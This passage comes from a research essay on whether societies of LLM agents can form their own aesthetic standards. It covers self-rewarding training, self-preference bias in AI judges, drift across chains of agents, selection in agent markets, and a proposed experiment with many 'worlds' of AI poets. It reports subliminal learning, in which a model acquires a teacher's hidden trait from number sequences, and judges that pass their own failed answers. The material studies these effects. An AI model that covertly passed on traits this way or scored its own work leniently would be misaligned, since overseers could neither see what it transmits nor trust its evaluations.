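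Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2, now a very old model, and trained it first on human examples. Two rounds of training on its own verdicts then raised its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4%, with GPT-4 as the judge. The gains did not extend to mathematics and logical reasoning. The average answer also grew from 1,092 characters to 2,552, which may explain part of the improvement, since judges often favour longer answers.

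The judging also improved. The model's rankings of answer pairs matched people's 65.1% of the time before it had seen any examples of judging, and 81.7% of the time at the end. But 13.6 points of the 16.6-point gain came from 1,630 example verdicts that the team had kept because they matched human rankings. The two self-rewarding rounds added only 3.0 points. People had also written the scoring criteria. Because judging was measured by agreement with people, a model that had begun to develop a different standard would have scored as a worse judge.

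Later work found less improvement in judging. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) compares a version in which the model also judges its own judgements with the ordinary loop plus a control on length. In the ordinary loop, the judge's agreement with people was 63.0% after the first round and 61.5% after the fourth. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) explains that the loop teaches the model less over time because the writer's worst answers come to resemble its best ones as it improves, and a pair of similar answers carries little information. Taking the rejected answers from an earlier version of the model and the preferred answers from a later one restored the contrast and gave better results in fewer rounds.

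Training a model on its own verdicts can also make it worse. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's verdicts on its own answers matched those of GPT-5, which they treated as correct. A small Llama model whose safety verdicts matched 84.8% of the time raised its quality score from 89.9% to 92.2% over three rounds. When the team flipped enough verdicts to lower the initial agreement to about 80%, the model barely improved, and at 72.1% it lost 13.3 points. These thresholds differ between models and tasks.

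To see how much of the damage came from the changing judge, Zhu and colleagues repeated the run at 72.1% with the judge frozen after the first round. Quality fell by only a further 0.1 points, compared with 12.8 points when the judge kept changing. When a model trains on its own verdicts, therefore, mistakes in one round change how it judges in the next.

That is the kind of feedback a new standard would need, but a judge can also lose its old standard without adopting a new one. After the heaviest flipping, the model's verdicts matched GPT-5's 43.8% of the time. Random guessing between two verdicts would match about 50% of the time, and a judge that consistently applied the opposite standard would match close to 0%. The model's result is much nearer to guessing, so it looks more like confusion than a rival view of safety.

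### Judges and their own work

Every judge in a self-rewarding loop marks its own work, and many do so too generously. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text avoids commas or a piece of code passes a test. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it. On the code tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times more likely to pass a failed answer if it had written the answer itself, although it made few mistakes overall. Judges also favoured answers from models in their own family. A majority vote among judges from five families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

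*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that in medical question answering, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Recognising a name does not explain this bias, since showing the judges which model had written each answer made it about 8% smaller. The judges favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as their own.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that stronger models prefer their own answers more, often because those answers are better. Unjustified self-preference persists mainly on questions the judge gets wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that much of this comes from the judge's uncertainty, since a judge that could not solve a problem may vote for a wrong answer whoever wrote it. They therefore replaced the judge's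 wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model and measured how much the vote changed. On average, uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, though some models still showed a clear bias.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) provides evidence for the same conclusion. In one experiment, judges scored selections they had made, which carried no trace of their writing style. Their apparent self-preference was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for the selections' quality and the judges' strictness.

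The distinction matters for judging whether models favor their own work because it is theirs, but it matters less in a training loop, where a judge that can't recognize its own mistakes will reward them whatever the reason. Poems also have no answer key, so it is hard to find an "equally wrong" poem for comparison. A hundred copies of one model reviewing one another are in much the same position. If each tends to prefer what it would have written, their praise will tend to bring the group back to its inherited style.

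### A new standard or a sharper old one

The case that self-training only sharpens what a model inherited is strongest when the model's reward is its own confidence. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) start from the principle that self-training cannot create information that is not already in the model. They argue that models can still improve because they are often better at recognising a good answer than at writing one. Training a model on its own judgments makes it write the answers it could already recognise as good, which they call sharpening.

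The arithmetic is simple. If the reward r in the usual factor e^(β × r) is the logarithm of the answer's old probability, then

new probability ∝ old probability^(1 + β).

Suppose a model writes a spare ending 60% of the time and an ornate one 40% of the time, and β is 1. Each round squares the odds, so the share of spare endings rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. A small preference becomes nearly universal, but whichever ending was more common at the start stays more common. If the model had started with 40% spare endings, they would have nearly disappeared.

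*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with this kind of reward, the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. This seems to favour the opposite view, but a "poor" starting model here means one that gives even its most likely answer a low probability. The proof shows that the effect of this low confidence fades, not that a different answer becomes the most likely one.

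He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, extend the argument to models that learn from agreement. In one such method, a model answers a question many times and is rewarded for every answer that matches the most common one. They show that methods based on confidence or agreement all converge towards sharpening the model's initial preferences. In their experiments, performance rose and then fell, and when it fell depended more on the model than on the engineering. Performance improved more steadily when rewards came from checking answers, in cases where checking an answer is easier than producing it. Their analysis does not cover loops like Yuan and colleagues', in which the model gives a reasoned verdict.

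Huang and colleagues' principle applies to facts about the outside world, because a closed loop cannot learn those its model lacks, such as the answer to a problem it has no means of solving. But a taste for spare prose need not be a fact about anything outside the group, so the principle may not prevent a group from developing one. Chance can lead two copies of the same loop to different tastes, just as urns with the same starting balls settled at different mixtures. The copies would draw different answers, form different pairs and train slightly different judges, and Zhu and colleagues' frozen-judge comparison shows that changes in a judge can build on themselves.

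Verdicts from peers would add a second source of difference. Suppose the poets judge one another's work with their notes in front of them, and a developer trains the model on the winners and losers. The notes influence which poem wins, but the training pair contains only the two poems, and Tan and colleagues' results suggest that the notes should be left out. If the notes had raised the share of winning poems written in a spare style from 60% to 75%, training would push the model towards the society's taste instead of a fresh copy's. A copy that had never seen the notes might then write spare prose. It might also judge differently, since Yuan and colleagues' model became a slightly better judge without any new examples of judging.

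This route is plausible, but the published loops do not use it. They start from criteria that people wrote or from the model's own confidence, and their designers count departures from an outside judge as errors. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a sequence of training methods in which people gradually stop supplying individual judgements, then rewards, then tasks. Even in the last stage, the objectives can still come from people. They also warn that writers and judges may adapt to each other while their performance by independent criteria stalls or declines. On present evidence, sharpening explains most of what these loops do. A society that trained on its members' verdicts could go beyond sharpening if the members' notes contained a standard worth learning and repeated training did not degrade it into noise.

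## Passing a standard on to newcomers

Models that had no part in forming a society's standard could learn it by training on the society's verdicts, but giving new members something to read takes less compute. Suppose a developer replaces one of the hundred poets with a fresh copy of the model every three or four days, so that none of the originals remains after a year. If the reviewers still mark down poems that explain themselves, the objection has outlasted the agents that first made it. If the objection fades as those agents leave, it may have persisted only because they remembered what the others had just said.

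The society's archive can hold works, verdicts and reviews that state criteria. A newcomer might learn to judge new work from any of these, or it might learn much less. If it reads only the poems, it may write bare lists but find no fault with anything else. The verdicts would also show which poems won, and the reviews would give reasons, but the newcomer could repeat those reasons without being able to apply them to a short story.

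The best evidence of transmission therefore comes from comparing newcomers' judgments of unfamiliar work with those of fresh copies that have not read the archive. Suppose the old poets choose the more reticent of two short stories 80 times in 100, fresh copies do so 55 times, and newcomers who have read the archive do so 75 times. Reading the archive has closed 20 points of the 25-point gap between fresh copies and the old poets. If fresh copies also chose the reticent story 80 times, newcomers would share the old poets' preference without reading the archive.

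Anagnou and Salge (2026) make a similar distinction for norms in *In Search of Machine Normativity*. They count a shared pattern of behaviour as a norm only if the group maintains it by reacting to those who conform and those who don't. If a pattern persists after researchers remove the agents' means of rewarding and punishing one another, and the same group never maintained it earlier, it may be "emulated", meaning that people maintained the pattern and the model learned it in training.

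### What survives retelling

If a society passes on only its works, each generation may alter them. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured this with chains of agents. The first agent in a chain received a text written by a person and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. The next agent received the same instruction and the first agent's output, and so on for 50 steps. The team ran 1,800 chains, five for each combination of six models, three instructions and 20 starting texts.

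They tracked the texts' toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, looking for what students of cultural evolution call attractors, forms that texts tend towards from many different starting points. For each property they fitted a straight line:

value after 50 steps = I + s × starting value.

If the same rule applied to every further 50 steps, the value would settle at I / (1 − s), called the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. For example, if I is 0.4 and s is 0.2, the position is 0.5 and the strength is 0.8. A text starting at 1 would then reach 0.6 after 50 steps and 0.52 after 100.

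Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor in this sense. Attractors were strongest when agents continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, so agents with more freedom moved further from the text they received. Toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero. The change in length depended on the model. GPT-3.5 shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o mini lengthened them. The result of one step was often a poor predictor of the result after fifty. For example, when agents took inspiration from a text, Mistral's first versions were less toxic than those of the smaller Llama 3, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic.

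The straight line does not capture all of this. With both Llama models, the positivity scores formed two clusters, and a single attractor position can fall between them, where there are few texts. A strength of 1 also means only that the starting text no longer predicts the outcome, so two chains from the same text could still end in different places by chance.

All six models are old, but the inheritance view would predict this drift. In a related theory, Bayesian iterated learning, information passed along a chain of learners converges on the expectations they began with. After 50 retellings, a poem that the society valued for its reticence could have become whatever the model usually writes. But agents in these chains never see the original text, and nobody tells them that their version is worse. Newcomers who could read the first poems and the arguments about them could notice the drift.

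### Texts that outlive their writers

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a world with such an archive. Researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin placed 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid, where they had to find food and could live for at most 100 steps. An agent with enough energy could create offspring, which inherited a slightly altered copy of its personality scores. Agents could also leave short texts, called artifacts, which later agents could read, revise or destroy. The team ran eight conditions five times each, for up to 3,000 steps.

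To trace lineages, the researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 to identify which earlier artifacts each writer had reused, modified or referred to, based on the writer's memory, surroundings and reasoning when it produced the new one. They kept the links to which the model assigned a confidence of at least 0.7, then measured the longest line of descent, which averaged 175 links in the main condition. It averaged 102 in a condition with plentiful food and a longer memory, where agents produced a larger share of highly novel artifacts but built on them less. Lineages stayed shallow in a control condition where agents could write artifacts but not see any.

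The control makes it fairly clear that agents built on texts they found. It is less clear how far anything passed from one generation to the next. Runs in the main condition lasted 1,671 steps on average, or about 17 full lifespans, so many of the 175 links must join artifacts from the same generation. One agent could add several links by revising its own list of food locations. The model that scored novelty gave most artifacts a zero, so a typical link was a minor revision.

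Agents wrote some artifacts that told others how to behave, including contribution templates, exploration guidelines and a protocol for sharing energy. About 41% of the agents in a community read its artifacts, compared with 6% of outsiders. Late in one run, agents wrote some artifacts ordering everyone to report to a command hub and others urging readers to ignore such mandates. But the researchers did not test whether reading the guidelines changed how an agent judged a new plan.

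The model that analysed the communities found cultural norms most often in the control condition, where no agent could read an artifact, which suggests that many of the norms did not depend on an archive. The researchers think agents passed these norms on in messages and that the norms probably did not last. The norms may also have come from the agents' training, since the researchers attribute the agents' general cooperativeness to it.

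In the most extreme form of turnover, every agent is a newcomer at every step. Jones and Hauert (2026) created this condition in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* by giving agents no memory between cycles. They ran groups of three agents for 100 cycles, five times with each of two combinations of models from Anthropic, Moonshot and Google. The agents had an inbox, a shared store of texts, and a prompt telling them to be curious and creative and to "Explore and play!" The software gradually scrambled the letters and digits in each text and deleted it after about 16 cycles, so the agents had to rewrite anything they wanted to keep.

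The agents rewrote the text. Jones and Hauert searched for distinctive names, phrases and invented words that spanned at least 20 cycles, appeared at least ten times and never disappeared for more than ten cycles. They excluded terms that occurred in more than one run, since those might come from the models' habits. Each run still had unique terms, such as "Ghost-Orchard" in one and "Void Garden" in another, and some names lasted for nearly a whole run. In all ten runs, themes also recurred over more than 15 cycles in a more structured way than in shuffled versions of the same text.

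Comparing runs helps separate what a group's history added from what its models would have written anyway. It also shows some of the prompt's influence. Every group began to label texts by cycle number, which Jones and Hauert attribute to the prompt, because it included the number each time. They acknowledge that they cannot say whether the rate of decay caused the agents to organise themselves as they did, because they did not vary it.

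Most of what lasted was content, and a name can stay in a story for 90 cycles without any agent considering whether the story is good. Some groups came closer to passing on a standard by filling in a template each cycle, with slots for an overview, a scene, a reflection and a koan (a riddle used by Zen teachers). An agent with no memory could see from the last set of texts what the next should contain. But the template, like the fixed formats on Moltbook, did not show which of two koans was better.

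### Inherited rules and selection

Societies can also give newcomers the rules themselves. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had agents harvest a shared resource that regrew between rounds. Each round, every agent proposed a norm in plain language and the group voted. The software then sent the winning text word for word to everyone, so the wording could not drift. The agents judged for themselves who had broken the norm and could give up some of their own payoff to punish them. However, the set-up had no newcomers, so it did not test whether a norm would last after the agents who voted for it had gone.

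*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an influential early experiment, a donor game in which newcomers had to learn from survivors. Twelve agents each began with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, the software paired them at random, and one agent in each pair could give units to the other. The recipient received double the amount given, so a gift of 4 units became 8. No two agents met twice, but donors learned how recipients had behaved towards others, so an agent could benefit from its own generosity only through its reputation.

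After the 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived and six new ones replaced the rest. The newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own, and the cycle repeated for ten generations. Societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative and developed elaborate rules for dealing with free riders, some of which depended on how a recipient's own past recipients had behaved. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents accumulated little, and GPT-4o agents grew less trusting. Results also differed between runs with the same model.

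Selection appears to have kept the good strategies and newcomers to have learned from them, but the model's tendencies in rewriting could also explain the result. Each newcomer writes a new strategy after reading the old ones. If Claude makes any strategy it reads a little more detailed and generous, ten generations of rewriting could produce elaborate cooperation even if the survivors were chosen at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that their design could not rule this out.

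Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, corrected this by adding a neutral condition, with copying but no selection. Their society had 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents that differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, all the agents tried the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units and earned 100 for every answer. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. The other market had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for each token (a short piece of text) that the agent wrote, so an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer.

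When an agent went bankrupt, the software picked a parent from the five most profitable survivors and had Claude rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation" for a newcomer. In the neutral condition, two randomly chosen agents left each round, and the newcomers' prompts came from randomly chosen parents. The agents had no memory, never learned the payment rules and received no feedback. The team ran each condition ten times.

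| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding prompts with descendants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Charge per token | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| Neutral | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% with selection. It also rose by 29 points, about half as much, in the neutral condition, which had no selection, so selection may explain only part of the larger rise. The neutral rise could be chance, as its p-value was 0.117 after correction for the number of tests. But rewriting does seem to favour longer prompts that ask for more careful work, and the increase in tokens under fines was not clearly larger than the neutral one. Selection had clearer effects on accuracy, which ended significantly above the neutral level in one market and far below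 it in the other.

The newcomers inherited prompts that read like a standard. Those in the first market included "Double-check your calculations" and "Accuracy always takes precedence over speed", while those in the second included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". No agent had argued for either policy or chosen whom to copy. The payment rules, which the researchers had set, determined which prompts were passed on. Neither policy would be a norm by Anagnou and Salge's criteria, partly because similar groups would have to be able to settle on different norms. Here the two markets pushed their groups in different directions so consistently that the groups' final results did not overlap.

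The second market also shows how newcomers can inherit a trait that nobody selected for. It did not penalize wrong answers, yet accuracy collapsed, because agents that write out less of their working make more mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy correlated with token use at 0.82. Similarly, if a society of poets kept its briefest reviewers, its reviews might become careless after a few generations, and an observer might mistake the carelessness for a new taste.

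### Traits that pass without an argument

In these experiments newcomers read text, which a researcher can examine to see what they were told. Training a newcomer's weights on the society's output is riskier, because a model can acquire a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual procedure:

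1. A prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves, for example, cats.
2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of random numbers.
3. Software discards any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Researchers train a "student", usually a copy of the same model without the prompt, on the remaining numbers.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

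*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation, based on the weights the two models share, of how the student picks up the teacher's liking for cats without reading about them. The liking slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, in a way that depends on accidents of its internal structure. A student with the same structure can reproduce those changes by moving towards the same liking. In a model with a different structure, nothing would link the numbers to cats.

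Later experiments mostly support the view that a shared base matters. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between an OLMo model and a Qwen model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find some transfer between different models, but it was much weaker. Using small Pythia models, they counted the students that were more likely than every control student to name the teacher's animal. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students met this criterion, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, 19% met it, with a median gain of 0.8 percentage points.

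Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small set of added weights (LoRA), but not when they trained the whole model. It also depended on using the same prompt in training and testing. After training under Qwen's default prompt, one student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with that prompt and 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. Tang and colleagues obtained the effect by training a whole Pythia model, so LoRA is not essential.

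The trait can be more complex than a favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy at counting letters, which the paper calls a learned capability, rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on a teacher's unrelated output. If a skill can be passed on this way, the ability to judge poems might be too.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) reports the closest experiment to learning from critics. Student models wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge with a hidden preference for one animal scored each list. The student received only the scores from the judge, and training made its higher-scoring lists more probable. The researchers compared each student with one whose judge preferred another animal. Of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, two failed a preliminary check, and in 17 the student's preference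 moved detectably towards its judge's animal. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the difference between the two judges' scores.

The shifts were small. In one example from Kim and Choi, the relative likelihood of the two animals' names changed by about 7%, and in several combinations the students' direct answers did not measurably change. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judges came from the other model family. But the risk is greater when copies of one model score one another's poems, because they share a base.

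This makes it harder to claim that newcomers learned a standard from criticism. Suppose a developer trains a fresh copy on a year of reviews, and the copy then marks down ornate short stories without any notes. It may have learned the reviewers' objection to ornament. Or it may have absorbed their dislike from patterns in their wording, much as the student absorbed a liking for cats. In either case it would judge unfamiliar work as the society does, but only in the first would it have learned the dislike from the reviewers' argument.

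Newcomers may learn to think about something more readily without learning to like or dislike it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that most earlier teachers loved the animal, so their students could have acquired either the love or just a readiness to think of the animal. Kim and Choi found that telling a judge it hated an animal did not change most of its leanings toward large or small numbers. A society that spent a year attacking ornament might therefore leave newcomers preoccupied with ornament without making them dislike it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own.

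A developer could check whether newcomers need the reviewers' arguments by training one group on the reviews and another on number sequences that the same reviewers wrote with their notes in view. If both groups came to mark down ornate stories, the arguments were not necessary. If only the first did, it learned something from the reviews that the second did not learn from the numbers, though it might have learned from the verdicts and ignored the reasons. To test that, a third group could train on reviews with the same verdicts but with the reasons shuffled between reviews.

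## What would count as evidence

Comparing newcomers trained on different versions of the reviews would show how a standard passes from one generation of agents to the next, but not whether the society developed the standard itself. To test that, researchers have to run the same agents through the year many times, because a single run doesn't show what the agents would have come to admire if the year had gone differently.

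### The music-market experiment

The best precedent is an experiment on people. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) asked why hit songs are so much more successful than average when experts so often fail to predict them. They built a website where 14,341 participants, most recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The software divided the rest into eight separate groups, or "worlds", and also showed them how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

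Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. In the first run, each participant saw the songs in a random order, and in the second, participants in the eight worlds saw them ranked by downloads. Each world had about 700 participants. The independent group had about 1,400, so that the researchers could split it at random into halves the size of a world. They split it 1,000 times to measure how much two groups of that size differ when nobody sees anyone else's choices. They then compared each song's share of downloads across all 28 pairs of worlds.

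The worlds differed from one another more than the random halves did, and the difference was larger when the songs were ranked. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity in the independent group. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

Seeing other people's choices made participants agree more within each world, so the winning songs looked predictable afterwards. Comparing the eight worlds showed that they weren't. Someone who saw only one of the eight charts might try to explain why its top song was bound to win. Someone who studies only one society of poets could make the same mistake, because they have no other society to compare it with.

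Some prominent agent simulations have only one run for each condition. Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026) describes five simulated towns of ten agents each, which the company Emergence AI set up identically except for the models. The Claude town had no crimes in 15 days and the Gemini town had 683. The Grok town began with one agent punching another, who hit back, and everyone there was dead after about four days. With only one town per model, nobody can tell how much of that outcome came from the model and how much from the early fight.

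### Agents in the same market

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the music-market design with 168,480 agents. For each of 13 models, they ran one independent world, eight worlds where agents saw how many recommendations each song had, and eight where they also saw the songs ranked by that number. The 48 songs were new, and the agents received only titles and lyrics. Each agent picked four titles, read the lyrics and recommended any number of them. The software updated the counts before the next agent's turn.

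The models' worlds diverged, often much more than people's had. Among models that do not reason at length before answering, differences between worlds were more than twice the human level. Reasoning models' differences were only modestly higher than the human level on average, and three of these models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell slightly below it when the list was ranked. For all 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices in ranked worlds predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the independent world did. The comparison with people is rough because the people, unlike the models, heard the songs.

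These results count against the view that present agents barely influence one another, at least when they can see running counts. But none of the worlds had a standard of quality, because each agent took a single turn and had no memory of anyone else's. Each world's history existed only in its counts. Without them, an agent from a world where a song had won would be no different from one from a world where it had lost.

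### Designing the study

A study of the poets could start with 40 worlds of 20 copies each, all with the same weights, prompt and starting archive. Before any contact, every agent would score a set of poems and short stories. The poets would then write and review for a year, scoring new sets at intervals. All the scored works would come from outside the worlds, and some should be in forms the poets had never discussed.

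The models' weights have to stay fixed throughout the experiment, which rules out many commercial services. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that one hosted model's answers differed from those it had given two months earlier on 33.6% of questions, when ordinary variation would have produced about 2%. If such a change happened during the experiment, a researcher might mistake it for a change in the agents' standards.

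Three control conditions would each need their own 40 worlds. In the first, agents work alone, with the same number of calls to the model as agents in a society. In the second, agents receive real reviews and votes, but the software shuffles them so that each poem gets the feedback meant for a different poem. In the third, the neutral condition, agents imitate poems drawn at random from their world's archive, and nobody reviews or votes.

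Experiments need a control in which agents work alone, because conversation can change agents' answers even to unrelated questions. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) reports an example. In each run, eight copies of a Qwen model read private briefings and then held 30 rounds of conversations about how to divide a budget. Before and after, each copy answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. In two budget problems, the copies' answers shifted by about 0.92 and 0.91 points more, summed over five traits, than those of copies that had only read the briefings.

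Other copies read the same briefings and made as many calls to the model, but wrote alone. On the two problems, their answers shifted by 0.69 and 0.71 points more than those of copies that had only read. At least three quarters of the apparent effect of conversation therefore occurred in copies that had no partner, and the rest could be due to chance (p = 0.14 and 0.39). Zheng and colleagues conclude that interaction changes agents, and the copies that conversed did shift more on both problems. But without the copies that wrote alone for comparison, the effect of conversation would have looked about four times as large as the estimate.

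At the end of the year, the researchers would remove the audience and its verdicts. They would also give the archive to fresh copies of the agents and see how they judge unfamiliar stories. Two further interventions would test whether the agents treat their taste as a reason to disagree with others.

One test is to move some agents between worlds, along with their notes. A poet that had relied on its neighbours' verdicts should adopt the new neighbours' taste almost at once. If a poet instead holds its old world's standard, for example that a poem shouldn't explain its own meaning, it should keep faulting poems that do, tell the residents why, and change its mind, if at all, only in response to an argument. The residents' replies would be just as informative. If they can say only that nobody there minds such explanations, they have a custom but perhaps not a standard.

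The other is to reverse the vote totals, so that the least popular poems appear most popular. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts did this to the songs in a music market with 12,207 participants. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although Hashemi and colleagues note that songs with strong appeal eventually recovered. Agents that can condemn popular work should object to a reversed ranking and help the displaced poems recover. Hashemi and colleagues found less self-correction in a music market of agents than among people.

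### Separating a world's history from noise

The scores that agents give to unseen works can be divided into three parts:

score = shared part + world part + noise.

The shared part is the score agents in every world would give a work because they have the same model, prompt and task. The world part is what the members of one world add to or subtract from that score because of their history together. Noise is whatever is peculiar to one agent or one reading. Before dividing up the scores, the researchers subtract each agent's average, so that a world of harsh markers does not count as a world with different taste.

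Let S, W and N be the variances of the three parts, which measure how much each of them varies from work to work. If the parts are independent, two agents from different worlds agree only because of the shared part, while two agents from the same world also have the world part in common. The correlations between their scores are therefore

different worlds: S / (S + W + N)

same world: (S + W) / (S + W + N)

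and subtracting the first from the second leaves W / (S + W + N), the share of the variance that comes from a world's history.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that S is 2.4, W is 0.6 and N is 1.0, for a total of 4.0. The correlation between two poets would then be 2.4 / 4.0 = 0.60 if they came from different worlds and 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75 if they came from the same world. History would account for 15% of the variance. The table adds invented results for the other conditions. The solitary agents have no real worlds, so the researchers put them into arbitrary groups of 20.

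| Condition (all numbers invented) | Correlation, different worlds | Correlation, same world | Share due to history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before contact | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0% |
| Working alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0% |
| Neutral condition | 0.58 | 0.66 | 8% |
| Shuffled feedback | 0.59 | 0.68 | 9% |
| Full society | 0.60 | 0.75 | 15% |

In this example, random copying alone could produce about half of the 15%. Another six percentage points would depend on reviews and votes reaching the poems they were about, as expected if the poets were learning from criticism. The shared part would still be four times as large as the world part. Agreement between worlds would also have risen from 0.55 to 0.60, but it would have risen just as much among agents working alone, so the increase could not be attributed to the society.

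The three views of agent societies predict different results. If current agents barely influence one another, the full society should look like the agents working alone. If societies only amplify what their models inherited, the share due to history should be no larger than in the neutral condition, and any change common to all the worlds should exaggerate a preference that fresh copies already show. If interaction creates tastes, the full society should exceed every control on unseen works, and the excess should remain after the audience is removed. Researchers should decide before the year begins how large an excess they would accept as evidence, because with 40 worlds of poets, something will always look remarkable by the end of the year.

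Researchers also need to know how much their measurements vary when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) put the same questions to each model twice. For one group of questions, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so a shift of 2 points on those questions after a year would mean little. Measurements based on past texts can have a similar problem. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) measured changes in word meaning on Moltbook and found unusually high apparent change even after shuffling the texts between periods.

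Poets in the same world influence one another, so the 800 poets in each condition are not independent observations. If the researchers pair up the 40 worlds, each pair gives one estimate of the share due to history, and they can compare these 20 estimates with 20 from a control. A clear result can be impossible with too few worlds. In one of their side experiments, Zheng and colleagues had three runs in each of two conditions. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the p-value could not have been below 0.10 even if every run in one condition had exceeded every run in the other.

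### Why worlds may differ without a standard, or agree with one

The hypothetical 8% in the neutral condition would be real divergence. Poets in one world would score some short stories higher than poets elsewhere did, perhaps consistently. But like the urns, the worlds would have drifted apart through copying alone. Divergence shows that each world's history affected its scores, but the poets' scoring would still have to pass the four tests to count as a standard.

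Even a difference between worlds that exceeds every control could reflect a convention rather than a standard of quality. Suppose the members of one world come to expect the title below the poem and mark down any work with the title on top. Feedback would have taught them to score unseen poems differently from members of other worlds, but this difference would disappear if every test work had the same layout. A standard of quality, such as an objection to explained endings, should survive a change of layout and also appear in judgements of stories and essays.

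Agreement between worlds is no easier to interpret, as the unanimous groups in the naming game showed. Suppose the poets' memory has room for only a few pages. Short poems would be easier to keep, quote and argue about, so all 40 worlds might come to admire brevity. The world part would then be zero, even if interaction had produced that taste.

In that case, the evidence would come from the shared part. If fresh copies choose the shorter of two otherwise similar stories 50% of the time, solitary agents do so 53% of the time, and poets in every world do so 80% of the time, then interaction caused most of the difference. The standard may still not be the society's own, because the designers set the memory limit. To test this, they could double the memory in half of the worlds. If the taste for brevity disappeared there, the limit had selected it, as the payment rules selected prompts in the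 simulated arithmetic market. If poets with the extra memory still defended brevity, they would have found other reasons for it.

### Whether the criterion was there at the start

Even if the poets pass all these tests, someone can still object that the model already had the criterion and the society only brought it out. This is the hardest objection to answer, because answering it requires evidence that the criterion was absent from a network with billions of weights and from training data that nobody has read.

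The most direct test is to collect reviews from fresh copies under many different prompts. Researchers could gather 10,000 reviews from copies told to be harsh, generous, old-fashioned or bored, and count how many object to endings that explain the story. If none do, the researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate under those prompts is below about 3 in 10,000, because a higher rate would produce at least one objection more than 95% of the time. They should also show fresh copies pairs of stories that differ only in whether the last line explains the rest, since a copy may act on a criterion it never mentions.

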